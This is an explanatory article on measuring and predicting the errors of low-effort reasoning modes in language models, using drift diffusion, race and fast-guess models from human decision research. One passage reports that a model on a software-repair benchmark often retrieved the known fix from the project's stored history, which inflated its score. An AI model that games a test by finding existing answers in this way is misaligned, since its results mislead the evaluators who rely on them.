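# Measuring the error rates of fast reasoning modes in AI models with the psychology of speed and accuracy

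## What fast and slow modes are, and what it would mean to predict their errors

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models generate intermediate text before they answer, and their developers offer a setting that controls its length. Less intermediate text usually saves time and money but tends to raise the share of wrong answers. Anyone who picks a quicker setting would like to know how large that increase is. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem since at least the 1960s. They measure how often people err when they decide in a hurry, and they have mathematical models that predict the error rate. For AI evaluation, the practice of testing models and publishing how they perform, the question is whether the errors of a quick setting are regular enough to predict in the same way.

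Many people depend on these settings without having chosen one. A billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Non-paying users get quick answers from a lighter model unless they press a button marked Think.

### Reasoning models and effort settings

*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that produces an intermediate reasoning trace, which works through the task in steps before the final answer. Raschka warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally, since the definition doesn't require the model to reason as people do. If a user asks for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers, the trace might list the primes, add them in groups and check the total before the model gives the final answer, 5,117.

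OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says the length of a trace ranges from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Developers who use its models through the programming interface cannot read the trace, but they pay for its tokens and receive a count of them. An outside evaluator can therefore measure how long a model reasoned even when the reasoning is hidden.

An effort setting controls how much a model reasons before or while it acts, usually through a short list of named levels. AI companies train their models to respond to it. OpenAI calls the setting reasoning effort. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, calls it effort, and Google's *Gemini thinking* calls it the thinking level. In late 2026 the levels were as follows.

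| Provider | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max (each model accepts only some of these) | medium on GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max (some older models lack the top levels) | high on most models; medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Google | minimal, low, medium, high (each model accepts only some of these) | medium on Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash; minimal on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |

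An effort level does not fix the length of the trace. Anthropic describes effort as a behavioural signal rather than a strict token budget, and says that at a low level Claude still reasons about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips the trace at low effort on simple tasks where speed matters most. OpenAI's and Google's models also adjust the amount of reasoning to the request. A single error rate for "low effort" can therefore average over questions that the model reasoned about and questions that it answered straight away.

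Developers can also cap the number of tokens in a response, which is a much cruder control. Google describes its cap as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how the model allocates its reasoning. A model that hits the cap while still reasoning stops there, and the user may get a truncated answer or none. These failures are weak evidence of how well the model performs when it reasons briefly by design.

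### Four things called "fast"

The simplest example of a fast mode is the same model run at low effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the effort setting as one that adjusts computation without changing the underlying model. The model's behavior can still differ a good deal between levels, particularly when it works as an agent, carrying out a job over many steps with tools such as a command line. Anthropic notes that lower effort brings fewer and terser tool calls as well as less reasoning. On software repair tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, Sun and colleagues found that the average number of calls to the model rose with effort from 14.7 to 28.4.

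Many models do not allow developers to switch reasoning off entirely. OpenAI lists "none" among the reasoning levels of GPT-5.6, but its newer GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for it. Claude Opus 5.5 always has reasoning available, while Claude Haiku 5.5 lets developers disable it at high effort or below. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes Google's "minimal" level as being as close as possible to a zero budget, and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* warns that this level does not guarantee that thinking is off. Even with a budget of zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text in its answer, although it returns no separate trace.

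Switching reasoning off does not always make a job quicker. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. With reasoning off, it used fewer tokens per call, but the extra calls made the total cost 4.58 times as high.

A service may also send a request to a lighter model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, ChatGPT had a router that chose a model for each prompt. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users later got a manual choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". A later option, which OpenAI documented in mid-2026, let workplace administrators redirect reasoning requests from the automatic router to a smaller model called Thinking mini. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has instead used the same model for quick answers and deeper reasoning on the individual Plus and Pro plans.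 OpenAI says the quick level on these plans, Instant, does not switch to a higher level when a request is complex.

Elsewhere in ChatGPT, some users still get a lighter or substitute model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* assigns GPT-5.6 Luna to Instant on the free plan and GPT-6 Sol to Instant for paying users who have selected GPT-6. Subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro get GPT-5.6 at medium effort instead. Labels in other apps need the same care. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash comes to the Gemini app* (2025) describes "Fast" and "Thinking" as two ways of running one model, and "Pro" as a different model. Comparing "Fast" with "Pro" would have mixed the effect of less reasoning with the effect of a smaller network.

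Finally, a provider can run the same computation on a faster service. Anthropic and OpenAI both, confusingly, call this *Fast mode*. Anthropic's version delivers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, at a higher price and with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". OpenAI's version, known as Priority processing until 30 July 2026, is also up to 2.5 times faster, at a higher price per token. Anthropic has separate parameters for speed and effort, so a developer can buy long reasoning and fast delivery together. Faster serving need not change the answers, and it is not the subject here.

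When measuring errors, a fast mode is a model run at its low or minimal effort setting, or with reasoning switched off, and a slow mode is the same model run at a high effort setting. Routing queries between models mainly complicates the measurement, because an evaluator who does not know which model answered cannot tell which model's error rate was measured.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

The speed-accuracy trade-off is the tendency of people and animals to make less accurate decisions when they decide more quickly. For example, people tend to make more mistakes when they type faster.

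In *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, Hanks et al. trained two rhesus monkeys to judge the overall direction of motion in a patch of flickering dots and report it by looking at one of two targets. The monkeys could respond whenever they liked. In the "speed" regime, a correct response brought an immediate reward. In the "accuracy" regime, the reward came no sooner than 600 to 800 milliseconds after the dots began to move, so responding before then gained nothing. The monkeys took longer under the accuracy regime, by an average of 176 milliseconds in one animal and 159 in the other, and chose the right direction more often.

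The monkeys also became more accurate when they took longer, which would not have happened if they had merely delayed the eye movement. Hanks et al. concluded that the animals used the extra time to take in more evidence, and could explain the behaviour in both regimes with a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. In the speed regime, the monkeys decided on 43% less accumulated evidence, although the two animals differed widely (58% less in one, 23% in the other).

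For a language model, the number of tokens in the trace corresponds to viewing time. Plotting accuracy against the time or tokens allowed before an answer gives a speed-accuracy curve, and each effort setting puts the model at some point on that curve. The parallel is imperfect because the monkey got new evidence from the dots for as long as it watched, while a language model without tools has the whole question from the start, and a longer trace adds only text the model generates itself. Experiments need to measure whether that extra text helps as reliably as extra viewing does.

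### Three tests of predictability

Predicting a fast mode's errors means stating an error rate in advance and then finding that the measured rate is close to it. The prediction need not identify which answers will be wrong. Someone who fits a model to the dots experiment cannot say which trial a monkey will get wrong, and an evaluator could publish a sound figure of 12 errors per 100 questions without knowing which 12. Three separate tests follow from this definition, and a fast mode might pass one and fail another.

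Predicting errors could mean using a curve fitted at some reasoning lengths to estimate the error rate at others. Suppose an evaluator measures a model's error rate at average trace lengths of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The fitted curve should give the error rate at 1,000 tokens. Predictions at 200 or 30,000 tokens are riskier because those lengths fall outside the measured range. The evaluator needs actual token counts to fit the curve, because the names of the reasoning levels don't specify them.

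Some results cast doubt on whether the curve always rises. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a command-line terminal, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up, losing eight tasks and gaining five. However, they ran each task only once per level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The results fit a curve that flattens about as well as one that turns down. Anthropic's advice on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the curve flattens, with most of the gain achieved by high effort and any change beyond that uneven and dependent on the task.

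An error rate measured on some questions is easier to extend to new questions of the same kind than to other tasks. A large enough sample of graduate-level science questions should help predict the error rate on the next batch. But an average can hide large differences on individual questions. When Sun and colleagues raised the open-weight model Inkling from low to medium effort on a test of this type, it solved a net 16 more questions but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort.

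Extending predictions to other tasks is harder, because a fast mode may fail there in a different way. Anthropic warns that at low effort Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check when it works from long agent prompts. A test made of short, self-contained questions gives a model few chances to make those mistakes. The test can also favour the slow mode. In one benchmark of software repair, the project's stored history contained the correct fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the share of tasks solved at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the slow mode's apparent advantage on the original test may have come from finding existing answers, and an evaluator should not expect that part to carry over to jobs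 where no answer exists yet.

A fast mode's error rate may not hold after the model or its defaults change, and both change routinely. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* says that the model behind the Instant option can change as newer ones roll out. In an internal evaluation of financial, medical and legal prompts, OpenAI found that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI did not give the effort level, so the comparison does not isolate the fast mode, but a shift of that size would make an error rate measured on the older model nearly useless for the newer one.

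Default effort levels also change between models, which affects everyone who leaves the setting alone. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, records that OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium effort and that GPT-5.1 defaulted to none, but by GPT-5.5 the default was medium again. A request that leaves out the effort setting runs one level lower on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Claude Opus 5. Keeping the setting fixed does not keep the amount of reasoning fixed either, because Anthropic recalibrated the levels between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic tells developers who switch to the newer model to test the levels again on their own tasks.

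## How psychologists model the exchange of accuracy for speed

To predict the error rate at an untested speed, an evaluator needs a rule for how accuracy grows with time. Psychologists get this rule from accumulation models, like the one that explained the monkeys' choices, in which evidence builds up to a threshold. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag et al., 2025) lists the main patterns that such models explain, including the speed-accuracy trade-off, a difference in timing between wrong and right answers, and a long tail of slow responses. The most widely studied accumulation model, the drift diffusion model, covers choices between two options and gives the error rate as a short formula.

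### The drift diffusion model

Suppose a person has to say whether a patch of dots is moving left or right, and right is correct. In the model, the person keeps a running total of evidence, x, which starts at 0. Evidence for "right" pushes the total up and evidence for "left" pushes it down. The person answers "right" when the total reaches +a, and answers "left", which is an error, when it reaches -a. The number a is the threshold. (Some psychologists use a for the whole distance between the two stopping points, which is twice the a used here.)

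Over each very short interval dt, the total changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence for the correct option builds up, and s is the amount of noise. The term dW is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance dt. If no threshold stopped the process, the total after time t would have a mean of vt and a standard deviation of s√t. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so waiting longer makes the total more likely to favor the correct option. With v = s = 1, for example, both are 1 after one unit of time, but after four units the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

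Moehlis, Brown and colleagues, in *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*, derive the error rate by working out how likely an error is from any point along the way. Let p(x) be the probability of finishing at -a when the total currently stands at x. A moment later the total will have moved a little, and p(x) must equal the average of p over all the places it might have moved to. For very short intervals this requirement becomes

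(s²/2) p″(x) + v p′(x) = 0

where p′ is the slope of p and p″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Every solution has the form B + C exp(-2vx/s²), where B and C are constants and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. An error is certain at -a and impossible at +a, so p(-a) = 1 and p(a) = 0, and these two conditions fix the constants. Setting x = 0, where the person starts, gives

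error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

The mean decision time takes one more step. The total rises by v per unit of time on average, so its mean value at the moment of decision is v times the mean decision time. That final value is +a after a correct answer and -a after an error, which makes its mean a × (1 - 2 × error rate). Substituting the formula for the error rate turns this into a tanh(va/s²), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Dividing by v gives

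mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

With v = s = 1, the two formulas give these values.

| Threshold a | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.93 |

Extra time prevents fewer errors as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.53 units of time and prevents 15 errors per 100 decisions, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds about the same amount of time and prevents three.

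These are net figures. If a person with a threshold of 0.5 had waited until the total reached 1 in either direction, about 17 of the 27 errors per 100 answers would have become correct, but about two of the 73 correct answers would have become errors. Accuracy can therefore rise along the whole curve even if a slow mode gets a few questions wrong that a fast mode gets right, like the five that Inkling got wrong only after Sun and colleagues raised its effort level.

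Moehlis and colleagues rearrange the formulas to calculate the ratio of drift to noise from one error rate and one mean decision time. For example, the 12% error rate at a mean time of 0.76 implies that v/s = 1, which in turn predicts 27% errors at a mean time of 0.23. The prediction holds only if the drift rate stays the same when the person hurries, which it may not. In the experiment by Hanks et al., the estimated sensitivity to the dots was 36% higher under speed pressure in one monkey and 22% lower in the other.

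A measured response time also includes some time that has nothing to do with weighing evidence. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, divide this non-decision time into taking in the stimulus before the decision and carrying out the response after it. The model simply adds it on:

response time = decision time + non-decision time

Ratcliff and McKoon set non-decision time to 300 milliseconds in some of their simulations. If the times in the table are in seconds, adding this makes the first three response times 0.53, 1.06 and 1.66 seconds. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 then cuts decision time by 70% but only halves response time. An analyst who ignored non-decision time would therefore misjudge how much deliberation the hurried person had given up.

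A harder task and a lower threshold both produce more errors, but researchers can distinguish them by response times, which they cannot do from the error rate alone. Ratcliff and McKoon represent a harder stimulus as a lower drift rate, which makes answers slower, and an instruction to hurry as a lower threshold, which makes them faster. The slow end of the response-time distribution (the 90th percentile) typically moves about four times as far as the quick end (the 10th percentile) when the drift rate changes, and about twice as far when the threshold changes.

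Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to decisions that people make in a single stage and in less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. They specifically exclude reasoning tasks, which may involve several stages. In *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (1998), Ratcliff and Rouder suggest that a much longer decision probably consists of several attempts, perhaps with different information or a different threshold each time. A language model's reasoning trace looks more like a series of attempts than a quick judgment about dots. An evaluator can use the formulas to form hypotheses about fast modes, but would have to check each hypothesis before relying on it.

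### Slow errors and fast errors

Psychologists noticed early that the model described so far wrongly predicts that right and wrong answers take the same time on average. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) shows that the threshold determines how likely an answer is to be correct. In the notation used here, the odds that an answer is correct are exp(2va/s²) to 1, however long the total takes to reach the threshold. The model therefore predicts no relation between speed and accuracy among one person's answers when the task and instructions are held constant.

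According to Ratcliff and McKoon, data almost always contradict this. People's errors are typically slower than their correct answers when the task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and usually faster when the task is easy or the instructions stress speed. The model can account for both patterns if its quantities vary from one trial to the next.

Variation in the drift rate across trials makes errors slower, on average, than correct answers. Ratcliff and Rouder illustrate this with an equal mix of easy and hard trials. On easy trials, the drift rate is high, and the person is right 95% of the time and takes 400 milliseconds on average. On hard trials, the drift rate is low, and the person is right 80% of the time and takes 600 milliseconds. Errors and correct answers take equally long within each type of trial. But the hard trials produce four-fifths of the errors and fewer than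 half of the correct answers, so overall, errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers 491.

Variation in the starting point produces fast errors. A person might lean one way before the evidence arrives because of what came up on recent trials, for example. Suppose v = s = 1 and the threshold is 1, but the total starts at +0.5 on half the trials and at -0.5 on the other half. From -0.5, the total has half the usual distance to travel to the wrong answer and gets there on 36% of trials, compared with 3% from +0.5. More than nine-tenths of errors therefore come from trials that start closer to the wrong answer. Errors take 0.46 units of time on average, and correct answers take 0.65.

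This variation also raises the person's error rate, from 12% when every trial starts at 0 to 19% with the two starting points. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* reports simulations in which both the drift rate and the starting point varied. Removing both kinds of variability raised accuracy and eliminated the difference in response time between correct answers and errors.

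When both the starting point and the drift rate vary, the threshold determines which variation has more effect. In simulations by Ratcliff and McKoon, the starting point varied over a range of 0.07. When the two stopping points were 0.16 apart, the variation in drift rate mattered more, and errors were slower than correct answers. When the stopping points were only 0.08 apart, the total could start close to the wrong answer, and errors were faster than correct answers. Hurrying should therefore change how long errors take relative to correct answers, as well as how many there are.

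Variation in drift rate also puts a lower limit on the error rate, and this effect matters more for predicting a slow mode's errors from a fast mode's. In the simple model, a high enough threshold can make errors as rare as one likes. When the drift rate varies, it can be negative on some trials, meaning that the evidence favors the wrong answer and gathering more of it makes that answer more certain. If drift rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, they are negative on 2.3% of trials, and raising the threshold can't bring the error rate below that. Ratcliff and Rouder note that the model needs variable drift rates to explain why people's accuracy levels off when they have longer to answer.

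The usual form of the model describes this variation but doesn't explain its source. In *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off*, Duggins and Eliasmith (2024) instead keep each simulated person's settings fixed, and the variation comes from noise in a network of simulated neurons.

Each added source of variation also makes the model more flexible, and a flexible model can fit data even if it is wrong about the process that produced them. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a single neural network to fit more than 14.6 billion configurations of accumulation models, which differ, for example, in which quantities vary and which experimental conditions affect them. With so many versions available, a good fit to existing data is much weaker evidence for a model than a successful prediction.

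### Wald's test and the optimal threshold

The drift diffusion model began as a statistical procedure. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald in the United States and George Barnard in Britain independently developed the sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding between two hypotheses while the data are still coming in. Alan Turing and his colleagues used it at Bletchley Park to break the German navy's Enigma code. Psychologists then adopted the test as a theory of human choice, and Stone published a formal model in 1960 (Heitz, 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*).

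For example, suppose a tester must decide whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset. A head is 1.5 times as probable if the true rate is 60%, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The tester fixes in advance how strong the odds must become, then tosses until they reach that strength in either direction. If the tester stops when one side leads by five, the odds in favour of the chosen rate are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1. The decision is then wrong about 12% of the time and takes about 19 tosses on average. A tester who had to fix the number of tosses beforehand would need about 35 to be as accurate.

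Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each head then adds a fixed amount to a running total and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the total is a random walk between two thresholds. As the steps become smaller and more frequent, the walk becomes smoother, and its limit is the drift diffusion model.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all procedures with error rates no higher than some chosen values, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) extends the result to the drift diffusion model. For a given error rate, no other way of using the same evidence gives a shorter mean decision time.

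The best error rate depends on how much time and errors matter, which the theorem does not specify. Moehlis and colleagues consider a person who answers one question after another, with a pause after every answer and perhaps an additional pause after an error, and who wants as many correct answers per minute as possible. The best threshold depends only on the sum of the two pauses. With v = s = 1 and a total pause of 1 unit of time, the best threshold is about 0.40, which gives an error rate of 31%. With a total pause of 10, it is about 1.45, and the error rate falls to 5%. A high error rate can therefore be sensible when the next question comes quickly. Moehlis and colleagues also show that setting the threshold slightly too high reduces the rate of correct answers less than setting it too low by the same amount.

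The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that their strength is known. These conditions are easy to meet with a coin but harder to meet in an exam, where questions differ in difficulty and the candidate isn't told which ones are hard. A candidate who has waited a long time without a clear answer has reason to think the question is hard and that waiting longer will help little. It can then be better to settle for less evidence, so a fixed threshold is no longer the best policy.

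### Thresholds that fall with time

Some models represent this impatience with a threshold that starts high and falls during the decision, so a person who has already waited a long time will answer on weak evidence.

A falling threshold differs from a fixed one mainly in that late answers are less accurate, because a lower threshold gives worse odds of a correct answer. Suppose v = s = 1 and the threshold falls from 1.5 to 0.5 over the course of a decision. Answers given at the start are wrong 5% of the time, and answers given at the end are wrong 27% of the time. Errors are then slower on average than correct answers, even if the drift rate is the same on every trial. A researcher therefore cannot tell from slow errors alone whether the threshold fell or the questions differed in difficulty.

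A falling threshold also changes the distribution of response times. It ends slow decisions sooner, which shortens the long tail that a fixed threshold produces. Models in which evidence builds up faster as time passes have a similar effect. Ratcliff and McKoon describe one by Ditterich, who proposed it after finding nearly symmetrical response time distributions in data from monkeys.

A brain can trade accuracy for speed without lowering its threshold. Hanks et al. recorded from neurons whose activity rises as a monkey decides. Just before the decision, the activity reached about the same level whether the monkey was working for speed or for accuracy. Under speed pressure, though, the neurons carried an additional signal that did not depend on the dots. Adding such a signal to the evidence for both options is mathematically equivalent to lowering the threshold for both. If the signal grows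 during the decision, it has the same effect as a falling threshold.

### Race models

The drift diffusion model keeps one total, in which evidence for one option counts against the other. A race model keeps a separate total for each option, and the first total to reach the threshold determines the answer. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) proposed a race model called the linear ballistic accumulator, which leaves out moment-to-moment noise.

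At the start of each trial, every option gets a random starting total k, between zero and a fixed maximum, and a random speed d, drawn from a normal distribution. The correct option has a higher speed on average. Each total then rises in a straight line and reaches the threshold b after a time of (b - k)/d. The first total to reach the threshold determines the response, and the model adds non-decision time to get the response time.

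Errors happen when the wrong option's total starts higher or rises faster by chance. Suppose the correct option starts at 0.2 and rises by 1.0 per second, while the wrong one starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.6 per second. With a threshold of 1, the wrong option reaches it in 0.67 seconds and the correct one in 0.80, so the person makes an error. With a threshold of 2, the wrong option takes 2.33 seconds and the correct one 1.80, so the person answers correctly. The higher threshold gives the faster total time to overtake the other. But if the wrong option's total rises faster on that trial, raising the threshold cannot correct the error, so the model implies a limit to how much extra time can improve accuracy.

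If the evidence for both options strengthens by the same amount, a race model predicts a faster answer because both totals climb faster. The drift diffusion model predicts no change unless the noise also changes, because it uses only the difference in evidence between the options. Bogacz and colleagues show that a race between independent noisy totals cannot be reduced to the drift diffusion model, and so is not optimal in Wald's sense.

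Race models have a practical advantage for tests with more than two possible answers. The linear ballistic accumulator has exact formulas for any number of options, whereas the standard drift diffusion model has only two stopping points. If the test designer adds wrong options of the same strength, a race model predicts more errors at the same threshold, because there are more wrong totals that could reach it first by chance. Brown and Heathcote say their model accounts for both fast and slow errors and typically needs at least one parameter fewer than the drift diffusion model to fit the same data.

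### Fast guesses

The models described so far all assume that a hurried person uses less evidence. The fast-guess model, which Heitz traces to Ollman and Yellott, assumes instead that the person guesses on some trials, using no evidence, and answers the rest normally. In this model, more time pressure increases the share of guesses.

Suppose a guess takes 0.25 seconds and is right half the time, while a considered answer takes 0.65 seconds and is always right. Guessing on 40% of trials gives a mean time of 0.49 seconds and an error rate of 20%. Guessing on 80% gives 0.33 seconds and 40%. Accuracy plotted against mean time follows a straight line from always guessing to never guessing, whereas in the drift diffusion model it follows a curve that flattens as time increases. All the errors in this example are guesses, so errors are faster than correct answers on average.

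In Swensson's variant, the person guesses only when an internal timer runs out, so errors are slow. Neither this variant nor the original can easily explain why errors are sometimes fast and sometimes slow. Heitz thinks a mixture of guesses and considered answers cannot alone explain the speed-accuracy trade-off. But people can guess when they want to, and an experiment may contain some guesses alongside decisions made with a lower threshold.

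Hanks et al. suggest a way to detect guesses. Guessing reduces accuracy on easy questions as well as hard ones, so someone who often guesses will get some easy questions wrong. The table compares the effect of guessing with that of a lower threshold. The unhurried person has a threshold of 1 and noise of 1, and the easy, medium and hard questions have drift rates of 3, 1 and 0.5.

| Question | Unhurried error rate | Threshold lowered to 0.5 | Guessing on 30% of trials |
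|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2% | 5% | 15% |
| Medium | 12% | 27% | 23% |
| Hard | 27% | 38% | 34% |

On medium and hard questions, an evaluator would need a large sample to distinguish a model that answers on less evidence from one that guesses on some questions without engaging with them. On easy questions, the guessing model makes three times as many errors as the other. An evaluator who tested a fast mode only on hard problems would miss the clearest difference between the two.

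### The curve for an imposed deadline

In the experiments these models describe, people usually choose when to answer, but an experimenter can instead decide for them. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer between spatial incompatibility and Simon tasks* describes a common method, the response-signal procedure. Participants see the stimulus, wait for a signal, usually a tone, and then have to respond within a window of 300 milliseconds or less. The experimenter varies the delay before the signal and typically discards responses outside the window.

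People are less accurate for the same average time when they can't choose when to stop. In the simple drift diffusion model, a person who must answer at time T picks whichever option has more evidence. Bogacz and colleagues give the error rate as the probability that a normally distributed evidence total with mean vT and standard deviation s√T is below zero. With v = s = 1, this rate compares as follows with the error rate of a person who stops at a threshold.

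| Time (mean or imposed) | Errors when the person decides when to stop | Errors when the experimenter decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 27% | 32% |
| 0.76 | 12% | 19% |
| 1.36 | 5% | 12% |

People who can choose when to answer can respond quickly when the evidence is clear and save their time for decisions where it is unclear. A deadline sets the same time limit for both. Similarly, a hard cap on a language model's tokens could give a worse speed-accuracy curve than an effort setting that lets the model determine when to stop, even if the average number of tokens is the same.

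To describe results from the response-signal procedure, psychologists commonly use an exponential speed-accuracy curve that they credit to Wickelgren. It plots sensitivity, written d′, instead of the percentage of correct answers. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, such as sentences that are grammatical and sentences that are not. To calculate it, researchers take the share of targets that the person correctly accepts and the share of non-targets that the person wrongly accepts, convert each to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and subtract the second from the first. A d′ of 0 is chance. With equal numbers of the two kinds of item and no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 2 corresponds to 84% correct. The curve is

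d′(t) = λ(1 - exp(-β(t - δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that

The time t runs from the appearance of the stimulus to the response, and the other three symbols are parameters that researchers estimate from the data:

- λ (lambda) is the ceiling, the sensitivity that the person approaches with unlimited time.
- β (beta) is the rate at which sensitivity approaches the ceiling. A higher β means a steeper early rise.
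- δ (delta) is the moment at which performance first rises above chance. A person who has to answer before δ can only guess.

*Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a study of how people process sentences, combines the intercept δ and the rate β into a single measure of speed, δ + 1/β, which is the time at which sensitivity reaches about 63% of its ceiling.

For example, let λ = 3, β = 2 per second and δ = 0.3 seconds. A person who must answer at 0.3 seconds performs at chance, with a 50% error rate. At 0.8 seconds, d′ is 1.9 and the error rate, again assuming no bias, is 17%. The error rate falls to 10% at 1.3 seconds and 7% at 2.3 seconds, which is close to its minimum.

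Unlike the drift diffusion model, this curve describes only how performance changes with time, not how the person decides, which makes it easier to apply to something as different from a person as a language model. But one measurement is no longer enough to predict performance at other times. For example, two people could both have δ = 0.3 and a d′ of 1.9 at 1.3 seconds, which is 83% correct. If one has a ceiling of 3 and a rate of 1 per second, that person will eventually reach 93%. If the other has a ceiling of 2.2 and a rate of 2 per second, that person will never do better than 86%. To tell them apart, a researcher needs measurements at several times, including some late enough for the curve to have flattened.

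In the simple drift diffusion model, sensitivity under an imposed deadline grows with the square root of time and never levels off, so the model does not produce a curve of this shape. Sensitivity does level off if the drift rate varies from trial to trial, because extra time does not correct the trials on which the evidence favors the wrong answer.

Many tests report only the percentage of correct answers, so d′ can't be calculated. For this case, *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* uses a similar curve that starts at the chance level (50% with two options) and rises exponentially towards 100%. Because its endpoint is fixed, the curve can't account for questions that a person would get wrong however long they had. An analyst who expects such questions should estimate the ceiling from the data, as with λ in the curve for sensitivity, and set the starting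 level to match the test, such as 25% for four equally attractive options.

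## How well those models predict human errors under time pressure

The error rate in the drift diffusion model depends on both the threshold and the drift rate. To predict a person's errors under time pressure from their unhurried errors, a psychologist has to assume that an instruction to hurry lowers the threshold without changing the drift rate. This is part of an assumption psychologists call selective influence, under which a harder stimulus should change only the drift rate.

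A prediction that assumes time pressure changes only the threshold can be inaccurate if the drift rate also falls modestly. With a drift rate and noise of 1, a person with a threshold of 1 makes 12% errors, and halving the threshold should raise this to 27%. If the person also attends less closely when hurried, so that the drift rate falls by 30%, the error rate is 33%. The mean decision time only rises from 0.23 to 0.24, so checking that the person answered at the expected speed wouldn't reveal the problem.

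### Moderate time pressure

Ratcliff and McKoon (2023), in *Reexamining the Effects of Speed-Accuracy Instructions With a Diffusion-Model-Based Analysis*, refitted the diffusion model to four experiments, with over a million responses in total, in which people were told to be either fast or accurate. Many early analysts had kept some parameters the same under both instructions, but Ratcliff and McKoon let all of them vary. The threshold changed most, followed by non-decision time, and drift rates changed little.

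Where the drift rate changed, its variability from trial to trial changed too, and the two changes cancelled out in their effect on accuracy and response time. When Ratcliff and McKoon kept the variability the same under both instructions, the difference in drift rates disappeared. Since these changes in drift don't affect accuracy, they don't distort the predicted error rate. The change in non-decision time matters more in practice, because people in a hurry save some time by taking in the stimulus or making the response faster. An analyst who assumed that all the saved time came from deciding would predict too many errors.

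Children show a similar pattern. In *Autistic and non-autistic children’s perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, instructions to be accurate raised the threshold and lengthened non-decision time. The data were about 14 times as likely if the drift rate stayed the same as if it changed.

Other experiments have found changes in drift, and practice may explain some of the disagreement. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, people trained to judge moving dots over several sessions. Telling them to be accurate raised both the threshold and the drift rate, but the effect on drift was significant only at the beginning of training, while the effect on the threshold lasted. A curve measured on practised people is therefore probably a safer basis for prediction than one measured on beginners.

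Smith and Lilburn have suggested another explanation, summarised in *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited*. The drift rate and the noise may change during a single decision. If the evidence starts weak and strengthens as the visual system processes the stimulus, a hurried person answers using the weaker, early evidence. Fitting a model with a constant drift rate would then give a lower estimate of that rate under speed instructions, even though the person received the same evidence in the same order.

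### Urgency signals in monkeys

The monkey experiment by Hanks et al. provides a test that uses neural recordings as well as behaviour. They recorded from 70 neurons, 35 under each reward regime, in the lateral intraparietal area, a brain region involved in choosing eye movements. Under speed pressure, these neurons carried an extra signal, which neuroscientists call an urgency signal. In one monkey the difference between the regimes was present before the dots began to move, and in the other it emerged about 100 milliseconds afterwards. The signal also grew during the decision.

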